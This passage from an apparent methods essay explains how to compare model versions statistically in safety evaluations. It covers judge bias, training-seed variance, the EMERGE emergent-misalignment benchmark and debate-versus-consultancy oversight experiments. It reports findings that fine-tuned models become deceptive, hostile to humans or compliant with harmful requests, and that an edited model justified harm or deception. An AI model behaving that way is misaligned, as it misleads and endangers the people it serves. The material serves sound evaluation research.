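The same bias occurs in reverse at the top of a leaderboard, where sorting by score selects for luck as well as ability, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias when researchers tried several configurations and reported the best score. To avoid regression to the mean, researchers can collect fresh responses from the old model and leave the responses used to select the prompts out of the comparison.

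Sampling a model repeatedly on the same prompt shows how much of a recorded failure is due to chance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses repeat samples to measure how often the safety label changes when the wording stays the same. Models can fail by chance even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy. Models could solve nearly all of them in at least one of several attempts, but were often inconsistent between attempts.

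Fresh responses bring the old model's rate down to 43%, but the new model's is still 17%. The remaining gap is a real difference on these 600 prompts. It arises because the prompts were selected for the old model's failures, so five sixths are about health, where the new model has improved. Resampling responses to the 600 prompts would not reveal that the new model does worse on the 1,400 discarded ones, where its rate is 36% and the old model's is 24%.

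*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the safety examples used in fine-tuning can change which prompts a model fails on. A new version may therefore fail on prompts that the old version handled safely. Testing it only on the old version's failures can show that it fixed many of them, but not that it is safer overall.

Using a third model's failures to choose the prompts avoids regression to the mean, because chance failures in either arm don't affect the selection. Pulipaka and colleagues' comparison of two system prompts on GPT-6-Astra has this advantage, since a DeepSeek model's failures helped choose the scenarios. But the third model may share weaknesses with one of the arms. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets using various models and found that the choice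 of filtering model affected how other models ranked. The filtered sets could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filtering model.

A better remedy is to bring back some of the discarded prompts. The evaluator could test both models on the 600 failures and a random 200 of the other 1,400, then count each of those 200 seven times. On average this gives

[600 × (−26.7) + 1,400 × 11.4]/2,000 ≈ 0

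which is the correct effect for the original 2,000 prompts. The standard error has to take account of the weights, and both models need fresh responses to all 800 prompts. The evaluator still gets a thorough check of the known failures.

### Judges whose errors differ between arms

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it catches. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent responses that it flags. Together they determine the rate that the judge reports:

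judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose the true rate is 10% for both models and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. If the judge's false-positive rate is 5% for the old model, the measured rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5%. If its false-positive rate is 10% for the new model, the measured rate is 18%. The evaluator sees a rise of 4.5 points even though the intervention didn't change the true rate.

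Error rates that are the same in both arms are less dangerous. They multiply the true difference by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which shrinks an effect without reversing it. With 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the six-point fall in the 500-prompt example would look like 5.1 points. If the false-positive rate were 10% for the new model only, the fall would look like less than one point.

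Measurements of rare behaviours are especially vulnerable to false positives, because nearly all the responses lack the behaviour and could be wrongly flagged. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge still catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other responses, about 85% of the responses it flags are false alarms. A small change in the false-positive rate could easily outweigh the effect of the intervention.

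A judge may treat two versions of a model differently because an intervention rarely changes only the behaviour it targets. The new model may also write longer answers, add warnings or adopt another tone, and judges react to these differences. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) lists several known biases, including a preference for answers of a certain length or in a certain position and for the judge's own output. It adds a bias for or against models that generate text in the same way as the judge.

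*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on coding agents, whose repairs can be checked with tests. Three judges read repairs by 35 agents to the same 250 software issues. The judges' median rates of accepting failed repairs ranged from 40 to 66%. On the same issues, they were more likely to accept a failed repair if it came from a more capable agent (an average rank correlation of 0.82). This can bias comparisons between a new version and an old one, since the new version is usually more capable and its mistakes may be more convincing.

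Li compared 20 pairs of versions chosen in advance. The judged difference missed the test-based one by 3.8 points on average. In one pair, a change of settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered the success rate by −0.4 points according to the tests, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. Two of the judges reported significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across the 60 combinations of judge and pair, eight judged comparisons declared an improvement that the tests could not establish. (The tests are imperfect as well. Another model, shown the official solution but not the test result, disputed 23% of the failures that most judges had accepted.)

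A judge can also be wrong about which model did better. Li had judges assess customer-service conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In the retail tasks, a check of the final database put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, put it 17.8 points ahead. The customer-service policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o much less often, and GPT-6 Sol frequently cited the rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations. The judge and the database check were measuring different things, so an evaluator should decide beforehand whether breaking such a rule counts as failure and write the judge's instructions accordingly.

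### Blinding, human labels and extra judges

Blinding takes little effort and is worth doing. The evaluator removes the models' names, shuffles the responses from both arms together, and scores them all with the same version of the judge and the same instructions. This keeps the names from influencing the scores and a change in the judge from affecting only one arm. The style of a response can still affect how the judge scores it. The judges in the coding study saw only the repository's name, the issue and the proposed repair, and their errors still differed between agents.

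Sometimes an evaluator can remove the difference in style and score the responses again. Nawal and colleagues had the same judge score English translations of the commercial models' non-English answers. The harm rate changed from 57.4% to 56.3%, so that result did not depend much on the language the judge was reading. In a separate check on a sample of 163 Igbo answers to translated requests, however, the judge labelled 46.6% harmful in Igbo and 57.1% after translation. Either the judge misses some harm in Igbo or translation makes the answers look more harmful. An error of that size could account for much of the apparent safety of small models in Igbo.

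To correct the rates, the evaluator needs people to label a random sample of responses from each arm, without knowing which model wrote them. The labels give the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and rearranging the earlier equation gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The correction gives (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 10%, for the old model in the example and (18 − 10)/(90 − 10), also 10%, for the new model, so the false effect disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model judges and notes that published evaluations typically give the judged rate without a confidence interval.

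Labelling only the old model's responses saves money but can increase the bias. If the evaluator applies the old model's error rates to the new one, the corrected rate is (18 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 15.3%. The correction divides the false effect by 0.85, which increases it from 4.5 points to 5.3. With a poor judge the divisor is much smaller, so the false effect grows more. When Li reused the old version's error rates, the average error in the coding comparisons rose from 3.8 points to 19.5, and the correction increased the error in 59 of 60 cases.

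Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting each model separately avoided confidently ranking them in the wrong order, but the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points.

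Another method corrects the difference directly and doesn't need error rates at all:

corrected difference = judged difference on all prompts + average of (human difference − judged difference) on the labelled prompts

Suppose the judge's verdicts on 500 prompts show a rise of 4.5 points. People label both responses to a random 100 of those prompts, and their labels show a rise of 1 point, while the judge's verdicts on the same 100 show a rise of 5. The corrected estimate is 4.5 + (1 − 5), or +0.5 points. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. In the biology example, PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the gap, at about 14 points.

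The judge may contribute very little to such an estimate. In simulated audits with 80 labelled tasks, Li found that the test results alone gave an interval 14.9 points wide for the difference between two versions, and that adding the judges' verdicts on all the tasks narrowed it only to 14.2. An evaluator with a mediocre judge should probably spend any extra money on labelling both arms' responses to more prompts. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and weakening the claim when the rates clearly differ.

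Adding judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges with the error rates from the example decide by majority vote, the false effect falls from 4.5 points to 1.9 when their errors are independent, but stays at 4.5 when they all make the same mistakes.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. In the retail conversations, requiring at least three of four judges to accept reduced the error to 0.5 points, because the judges' biases pointed in opposite directions. In the coding comparisons, the judges were biased in the same direction, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges. Averaging the judges' probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points.

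A second judge is still useful as a check. When GPT-5.5 rescored the 1,448 pairs in the tool-admission study, the increase in harm was 5.4 points instead of 7.1. Harm rose with both judges, though the size of the increase depended somewhat on which one was used. This agreement cannot rule out a bias that both judges share, which is a concern here because both came from OpenAI.

### Searching for side effects

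Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows which behaviour to look for. An intervention may also change behaviours that nobody thought to test, and searching for them risks the same kind of selection bias as testing on past failures. Anyone who reads enough pairs of responses will find some difference, and it will look convincing on the pairs where they found it.

Pope and colleagues built an automated search that guards against this. It works as follows:

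1. Sort the prompts into contexts, which are groups on a similar subject, and have both models answer the same prompts in each.
2. Split the prompts in each context into two sets, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same set.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from the first set and ask it to describe how the models differ. This description is the hypothesis.
4. Show a second language model, the discriminator, the hypothesis and one response from the other set, without saying which model wrote it. The discriminator scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits one model's description or the other's.
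5. Test whether the two models' scores differ, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the hypotheses.

One test of whether the search finds real changes compared a Gemini model given hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without those instructions. The search ran four times for each persona, using prompts written for the other 35. In every run, at least one context produced a hypothesis that described the hidden persona, and on average 65% of contexts did. Given one response from each model, the discriminator would rank them correctly 94% of the time in the context that suggested the hypothesis and 88% of the time in other contexts, compared with 50% for guessing.

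They then applied the search to three real interventions, each with three collections of prompts. These are the average numbers of hypotheses that passed the test:

| Intervention | Persona prompts (135 hypotheses) | BOLD prompts (50) | TruthfulQA prompts (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on another model's reasoning** | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| **Editing ten facts in a model's weights** | 41 | 37 | 13 |
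| **Making a model forget Harry Potter** | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

After fact editing, a conventional test that measures the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to statements about its character showed almost no change. But the edited model's free-text answers kept returning to Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, so the edits had apparently affected unrelated answers. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

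The design pairs the two models' responses within each context, but the Mann–Whitney U test does not use the pairing. It pools the scores from both models, ranks them and checks whether one model's scores tend to rank higher, so differences between prompts remain as noise. A sign-flip test would avoid this noise, but the discriminator would have to score both models' responses to every held-out prompt. The extra precision would be most useful for subtle interventions like the Harry Potter one, where the differences that passed were weak.

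A hypothesis passes if it helps the discriminator tell the models apart, so it may combine several differences, and some of its clauses may be false. Finding no such hypothesis does not establish that the models behave alike, because the result depends on the prompts. The Harry Potter intervention had no detectable effect on the persona prompts, but on BOLD, which asks for completions about people and other named subjects, the altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers and got facts wrong. Pope and colleagues also caution that the search can miss rare failures and those that appear only under deliberate attack, because it examines typical responses.

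## Does a difference between two trained models show the effect of the training method?

Even if no responses are missing, the judge makes no mistakes, and the fall from 21% to 15% in the 500-prompt example is real, it is still a difference between two particular models. Repeating the training with a different random seed might produce a model with a rate of 12% or 18% on the same prompts.

Each training run is one observation of the training method, no matter how many prompts the resulting model answers. Similarly, in a drug trial with one patient in each arm, taking 500 blood samples from each patient would describe those two people precisely but reveal little about the drug.

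### Adding training runs to the standard error

Let σ be the standard deviation of the behaviour rate between runs of the same method. If each arm has S independent runs, and every run gives K responses to each of N prompts, then

(standard error)² = 2σ²/S + [V_prompt + V_response/(S × K)]/N

The first term is new. It has a factor of 2 because both arms vary between training runs, and adding more prompts or responses does not reduce it. The second term is the usual one for prompt and response noise.

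Assume that σ is 3 points. With one run per arm and one response per prompt, the squared standard error is 2 × 3² + 1.5², or about 20, so the standard error is 4.5 points. The six-point fall is 3.9 standard errors from zero as a difference between these two models, but only 1.3 as an effect of the method. With the prompt and response noise assumed earlier, other designs would give:

| Runs per arm | Prompts | Standard error (points) | Six-point fall in standard errors |
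|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 500 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, whereas adding two runs per arm cuts it by 40%. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is too low because the evaluator estimates σ from only a few runs. The threshold is about 2.8 with three runs per arm and 2.3 with five, so the six-point fall would be inconclusive with three runs.

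If the old model is a fixed starting point, such as a released model that the developer fine-tunes, only the new model varies between training runs, so the first term is σ²/S. With one run, the standard error is then 3.4 points, and the fall is 1.8 standard errors from zero.

### How much runs vary in practice

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and built several training datasets to try to improve their accuracy. They then retrained one configuration, based on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

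Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variance as about twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large. But three runs give only a rough estimate of this standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs scored nearly the same, while the third often left out the answer line that the test required, so they suspect that the variation comes from an occasional failure rather than an even spread. They calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs per arm. A 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

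Other properties varied little between seeds. For example, all three models reasoned in Greek, while the original model never did so on 1,000 questions. Fewer than 11 runs are enough to establish an effect that large.

A difference can be statistically significant across test items and still disappear when the models are retrained with new seeds. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a model to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. Training on 2,348 examples instead of 2,000 lowered its error rate by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.0. They then retrained at four training-set sizes with three new seeds each. The average error rate was between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size, so the apparent benefit of more data disappeared. Fine-tuning itself still helped, since the best prompt without it had an error rate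 of 6.2%.

Studies of safety and alignment training show the same mixture of fragile and robust effects. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. They counted how many of 440 harmful requests each result fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every combination, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed. Its size did: in the most extreme case, one run fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. (Response noise may account for part of that gap.)

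The variation between training runs also depends on the behaviour measured. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three ways of training a Qwen model to control its refusals. Across all training stages, the largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe responses to harmful requests and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless ones. Only the large effects of the training data far exceeded these gaps. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, two runs of an identical configuration differed by eight points in harm score before any attack. The study sampled its responses without a fixed seed, so this difference combines variation from training with variation from sampling the responses.

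The best evidence on σ comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which produced 150 one-billion-parameter models from 25 mixtures of pretraining data. Each mixture had three pretraining runs, each followed by two separate runs of the same safety training. A single model's rate of failing to refuse typically differed from its mixture's average by 3.4 points, close to the three points assumed above. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduced this error to 2.0 points. Comparisons that used one model per mixture ranked two mixtures in the wrong order 23% of the time.

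A model's answers to individual prompts vary more between training runs than its average score does. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa-large, five times on each of 13 tasks, using a different random seed each time. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. A list of the prompts that an intervention "fixed" may therefore apply to only one training run.

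### Resampling runs and prompts together

The ordinary paired bootstrap resamples only prompts, so its interval applies to the models at hand. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed an extension called the *Multi-Bootstrap*:

1. Draw training runs at random with replacement.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement.
3. Compute the difference between the arms, using only the runs and prompts drawn.
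4. Repeat many times and read off the interval.

In each resample, the evaluator draws one set of prompts and uses it for every run, because all runs answer the same prompts. In a *paired* design, each run in one arm has a partner in the other, usually because both started from the same pretrained model, so the evaluator draws whole pairs. In an *unpaired* design, the runs have no partners, so the evaluator draws them separately for each arm. If one arm is a fixed baseline, the evaluator resamples runs only in the other arm.

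Pairing runs works like pairing prompts. If ρ is the correlation between the behaviour rates of paired runs, the first term of the variance becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/S. With five runs per arm and a ρ of 0.8, the standard error in the running example would fall from 2.1 points to 1.3.

Sellam and colleagues tried both designs on 25 pretraining runs of BERT, an early language model. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's errors on sentences about 60 occupations and the real share of women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. They then trained the models further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, and the range fell to between 0.0 and 0.4. The ranges overlap, but most of the models became less biased than they had been before the extra training. Using the paired Multi-Bootstrap, the researchers estimated an average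 reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. Bias in these models was a further 0.064 lower on average. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Accounting for only one source of uncertainty would have overstated the evidence.

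Like any bootstrap, this one is unreliable with two or three units. A permutation test, which shuffles whole runs between the arms, is an alternative. With three runs per arm, there are only 20 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four, there are 70, and the smallest is 0.03. If the runs are paired, the test swaps the arm labels within each pair, and it needs at least six pairs to produce a p-value below 0.05. These tests treat the prompts as fixed.

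*SafeEvo* (2026) meets that minimum, with four seeds per condition. It compares safety training applied to a selected part of a network with the same training applied to a random part of equal size, and reports both the results by seed and a paired bootstrap over 159 prompts. On a Llama model, 8.8% of attacks succeeded in the worst run with the selected part, compared with 11.3% in the best of 18 runs with random parts. Because the two groups don't overlap, variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

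An evaluator also has to decide which stages of training to repeat. Fine-tuning one released model with five seeds shows how well the method works on that model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in the models' overall rates, the safety-training seed for 19%, and the data mixture for the rest. Repeating only the safety training would have missed the variation between pretraining runs. When both arms start from the same pretrained model, some of this variation cancels out of the difference between them, but the method could still work better on one pretrained model than on another.

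### Which part of the training caused the change?

Even ten runs per arm would not show why a behaviour changed. A fine-tuned model differs from the original because of the answers (completions) it learned to imitate, the topic and format of the examples, and the additional training itself. To separate these effects, researchers train a *control* model on the same prompts with different completions and keep everything else about the training the same.

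Suppose the original model misbehaves on 5% of unrelated prompts. After training on bad medical advice the rate is 20%, and after training on good advice for the same questions it is 8%. The first model has risen by 15 points and the control by 3, so the badness of the advice accounts for 12 points:

(20 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 20 − 8 = 12

The original model's rate cancels out of the difference between the two trained models, so measuring it doesn't make the 12-point estimate more precise, but it does show that ordinary fine-tuning added three points.

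Fraser and colleagues investigated why training on harmless data made models less safe. As a control, they kept the questions but had the original Llama model write the answers, then trained it on those answers with five seeds. The resulting models complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than the original, and far less often than models trained on human-written answers. Fine-tuning itself therefore explains little of the damage, and the content or format of the human answers is the more likely cause.

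Training on the control data can itself change the behavior being measured. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions from an internet forum, paired with either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted human answer. Both sets made the models more misaligned in general, and the low-voted answers did so more. The difference between the two results measures the effect of low-voted answers relative to high-voted ones, which is smaller than their effect relative to no fine-tuning. The two sets of answers may also differ in length or tone, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of quality.

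### EMERGE

The largest study with matched controls so far is about *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues published a benchmark for it, called EMERGE, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, making 104 models, and trained a benign control for each one. For 12 of the datasets, the control used the same prompts.

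The test has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours. Each model gave ten responses to every prompt, and two judge models scored them. To keep the focus on unrelated behaviour, the analysis leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, with r as the original model's rate and r′ as the fine-tuned model's rate on the same items, the score is

shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

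A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every scored response became misaligned. Dividing by 1 − r makes a rise look large when r, the original rate, was already high. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B started with a deception rate of 70%, and its average rise of 12 points became a shift of 0.43.

These are the average shifts:

| Behaviour | Misaligned completions | Benign controls |
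|---|---|---|
| **Deception** | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| **Hallucination** | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| **Discrimination** | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| **Hostility to humans** | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| **Abusive content** | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| **Dangerous content** | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| **Sycophancy** | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| **Weapons of mass destruction** | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| **All eight** | 0.233 | −0.023 |

The controls barely changed on most behaviours, which is strong evidence that the misaligned completions caused the rise. Deception is an exception, because training on good answers made the models less deceptive. That improvement accounts for about a fifth of the 0.543 gap between the two columns.

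Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, but the overall comparison averages over 104 combinations. Even if single runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, that variation would give the average gap of 0.257 a standard error of only about 0.03. How far this result applies to other narrow datasets depends on how typical these 13 are.

Comparisons between the eight models are weaker. Their average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with four models between 0.197 and 0.236. Bootstrap intervals from resampling test items overlapped for only one pair of neighbours in the ranking, but Domingues and colleagues point out that these intervals leave out variation between training seeds. A rough estimate of that variation comes from the controls, whose average shifts had a standard deviation of 0.063, though this also includes real differences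 between models and datasets. If fine-tuned models varied that much between runs, two averages over 13 datasets would have to differ by about 0.05 to be distinguishable. The order of the four models in the middle would then be uncertain, but the top two and bottom two would keep their places.

One run of a single combination can leave the cause of a shift unclear. Ministral's control for insecure code, which was trained on secure code, had a shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Insecure code was the only dataset whose control used different prompts. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may have caused part of the shift. The run could also have been unusual, and retraining that control a few times would help show whether it was.

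The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect weaker influence from the fine-tuning than in the other models, rather than resistance to emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning method, which trains small add-on matrices called adapters, changed the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. The study's other stated limits include its reliance on judge models checked against one person's labels and its use of a single adapter configuration.

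### Does a shared seed rule out training randomness?

Domingues and colleagues argue that training randomness cannot explain a difference between a misaligned model and its control, because both were trained with the same seed. However, an appendix lists the adapter seed among the differences between the two. The argument would fail even if every pair shared a seed.

Training two models with the same seed gives them the same random choices, but those choices can affect each model differently. The models learn from different completions, so they diverge from the first update, and a given order of examples may happen to increase misalignment in one but not the other. In the variance formula, a shared seed removes training randomness only if ρ is 1, and ρ can't be estimated from a single pair of runs.

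A shared seed may not produce matching models even when the training data are identical. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the team repeated one pretraining run with the same data and seed, then applied the same safety training. They measured how closely two models' rates of failing to refuse agreed from prompt to prompt:

| What the two models share | Correlation |
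|---|---|
| **One pretraining run** | 0.985 |
| **Pretraining data and seed, in separate runs** | 0.844 |
| **Pretraining data only** | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed made the runs only slightly more similar than using different seeds, because tiny differences in the order of the processors' calculations were enough to make them diverge. The runs in EMERGE had less opportunity to diverge in this way, since fine-tuning an adapter takes far fewer steps than pretraining. But they also had different training data, which is a much larger disturbance.

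Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds, and subtracted the secure result from the insecure one for each seed. If sharing a seed removed training randomness, a model's two differences should match apart from response noise. On a ten-point alignment scale, the differences were 3.1 and 4.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.0 and 2.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and another three did so with one. Response noise could explain some of the disagreement between seeds, since each model gave only 720 responses. Still, these results don't support using a control with the same seed in place of more runs.

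A laboratory can check how much a shared seed helps. If each arm uses the same five seeds, pairing a model from one arm with a model from the other gives five pairs with matching seeds and 20 without. If the difference between the two models varies much less across the matching pairs than across the other 20, sharing the seed has made the comparison more precise.

### When there is only one run

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how that model behaves. One training run and enough prompts can show this, even if another run would have produced a model that behaves differently, because users will never use that other model. The result is no longer sufficient when the developer retrains the model or another laboratory wants to adopt the method.

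With one training run per arm, an evaluator can attribute only large differences to the method. With 500 prompts and a σ of 3 points, a difference would have to be about 9 points to be significant. With the σ of 4.4 points found for the Greek models, it would have to be nearly 13. These thresholds use σ values from other experiments, which is risky because σ can vary widely even between two measures of the same models, as it did in *Safety for Whom?* (2.3 and 8.0 points). An evaluator who takes σ from another experiment should state the value so that readers can substitute their own.

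Sampling more responses from the same model doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. *SHARD* (2026), which studies an alignment method that trains models on their own reworded answers, lacked the resources to retrain its models with several seeds. It instead generated five responses to each of 50 prompts. The results varied little, which suggests that random variation between responses does not explain the reported gains, but the study acknowledges that this check does not replace retraining.

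A laboratory with money for a few more runs can use it well by repeating one configuration before comparing many. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend this order because their repeat runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. A laboratory that wants to make a general claim can also do single runs on several models and datasets, as EMERGE does, and rely on the average.

Extra runs help only if the laboratory reports all of them. The model that Hoque and Hossain highlight had an error rate of 3.5%, the lowest of their 16 runs. Three new runs with the same amount of training data averaged 4.1%, which is a better estimate of the error rate someone else would get with the method.

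Repeating the experiment on a smaller model takes less compute, but the effect may not appear there. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the two models that became misaligned with both seeds had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. A pilot study on an 8-billion-parameter model could have measured the variation between runs but missed the effect.

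## How can oversight methods be compared on the same items?

An intervention can also change how someone checks a model's answers. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In *consultancy*, the usual baseline, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is normally correct half the time. Each item is a question or transcript whose correct verdict the experimenter already knows, and the outcome is whether the judge reaches that verdict. The experiment therefore measures the judge's performance as well, whereas the earlier comparisons used the judge only to score answers.

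A language model can judge the same item with both methods because nothing from the first conversation carries over to the second. A person who has read a debate about a question will remember its arguments when an adviser discusses the same question. That person can therefore give a fresh judgment with only one of the methods, much as Joyce's doctors could see only one of two outcomes.

### Swapping items between two groups of judges

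A *crossed design* gets around this by giving each item to both methods but never twice to the same person:

| | Items 1–100 | Items 101–200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Debate | Consultancy |
| **Group 2** | Consultancy | Debate |

Suppose debate raises accuracy by 8 points, and the first hundred items are 10 points easier than the rest. Group 1, which uses debate on the easier items, will score 18 points higher with debate (8 + 10). Group 2, which uses it on the harder items, will score 2 points lower with debate (8 − 10). The average difference is 8 points, which is the true effect. Each person's general ability cancels because everyone uses both methods, and each item's difficulty cancels because every item is used with both methods. *Latin squares* extend this design to more conditions. *Attention extends beyond single words in beginning readers* used one to show every item in six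 conditions, while each participant saw each item only once.

If group 1 happened to know more about items 1–100 and group 2 about items 101–200, debate would look better than it is. Randomly assigning people to groups and items to halves turns this bias into random error.

Practice cancels too, as long as everyone works through the two halves in the same order, because general improvement then has the same effect as an easier second half. But practice with one method can affect later work with the other, which is called *carry-over*. Reading debates might teach group 1 to look for counterarguments, which would raise its later consultancy scores by, say, 4 points. Group 1's difference would then fall from 18 to 14, and the estimated effect from 8 to 6. If consultancy raised later debate scores by the same amount, the two carry-overs would cancel.

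Using only the first half of the data removes carry-over between methods, but each person then provides data on only one method, so differences in ability between people no longer cancel. Another option is to alternate the methods in a *Williams design*, which according to *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* is a kind of Latin square in which transitions between conditions occur equally often. This balances the after-effect of the previous item, but not learning that builds up over a session.

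If judges know that exactly half the advisers are wrong, they can use that balance as a clue, and a judge who has agreed with the first several should start to disagree. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) avoided a fixed split per judge for this reason.

### Learning to rely on the tool

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour from repeated use. They define the *immediate effect* as the change from getting the tool for the first time, and the *habituation effect* as the further change after using it on every earlier decision. Together these make up the effect of permanent use. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never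 had it. A negative skilling effect means their unaided judgment has deteriorated.

An experiment that decides at random, item by item, whether a person gets help can misjudge the effect of permanent use. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, so each extra percentage point of agreement with its advice adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points of accuracy. Suppose also that the tool makes people 20 points more likely to agree with its advice at first, and 40 points more likely after constant use. Permanent use would then raise accuracy by 40 × 0.6 = 24 points. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people who get help on half their items build up only half the additional trust, so they become 30 points more likely to agree and the experiment shows a gain of 18 points.

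Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others gain or lose it partway through. This removes the bias but needs many people. In simulations where trust grew as strongly as in this example, the design had a smaller overall error than item-by-item assignment only with more than about 175 people. When trust grew a quarter as strongly, it needed about 3,700. A typical oversight study is too small for that, so item-by-item assignment may still give the better estimate of the average effect, though not of how reliance develops.

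### Two sources of variation

Judges differ in how much a method helps them, and so do items. If J judges each assess all N items of a crossed design, half with each method, then

(standard error)² = V_judge/J + V_item/N + 4V_rest/(J × N)

V_judge is the variance of the method's effect across judges, V_item is its variance across items, and V_rest is the remaining variance of a single verdict. With 40 judges and 200 items, if the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across judges and 20 points across items, and V_rest is 0.15, the standard error is 2.3 points. An analyst who treated the 8,000 verdicts as independent would report about 1.0. With only 40 judges, the standard error could not fall below 1.6 points, however many items were added.

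V_rest includes the variance that arises when a particular judge is unusually bad at a particular item. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* notes that a counterbalanced design, with one observation per participant per item, cannot estimate this component separately.

### Experiments with human judges

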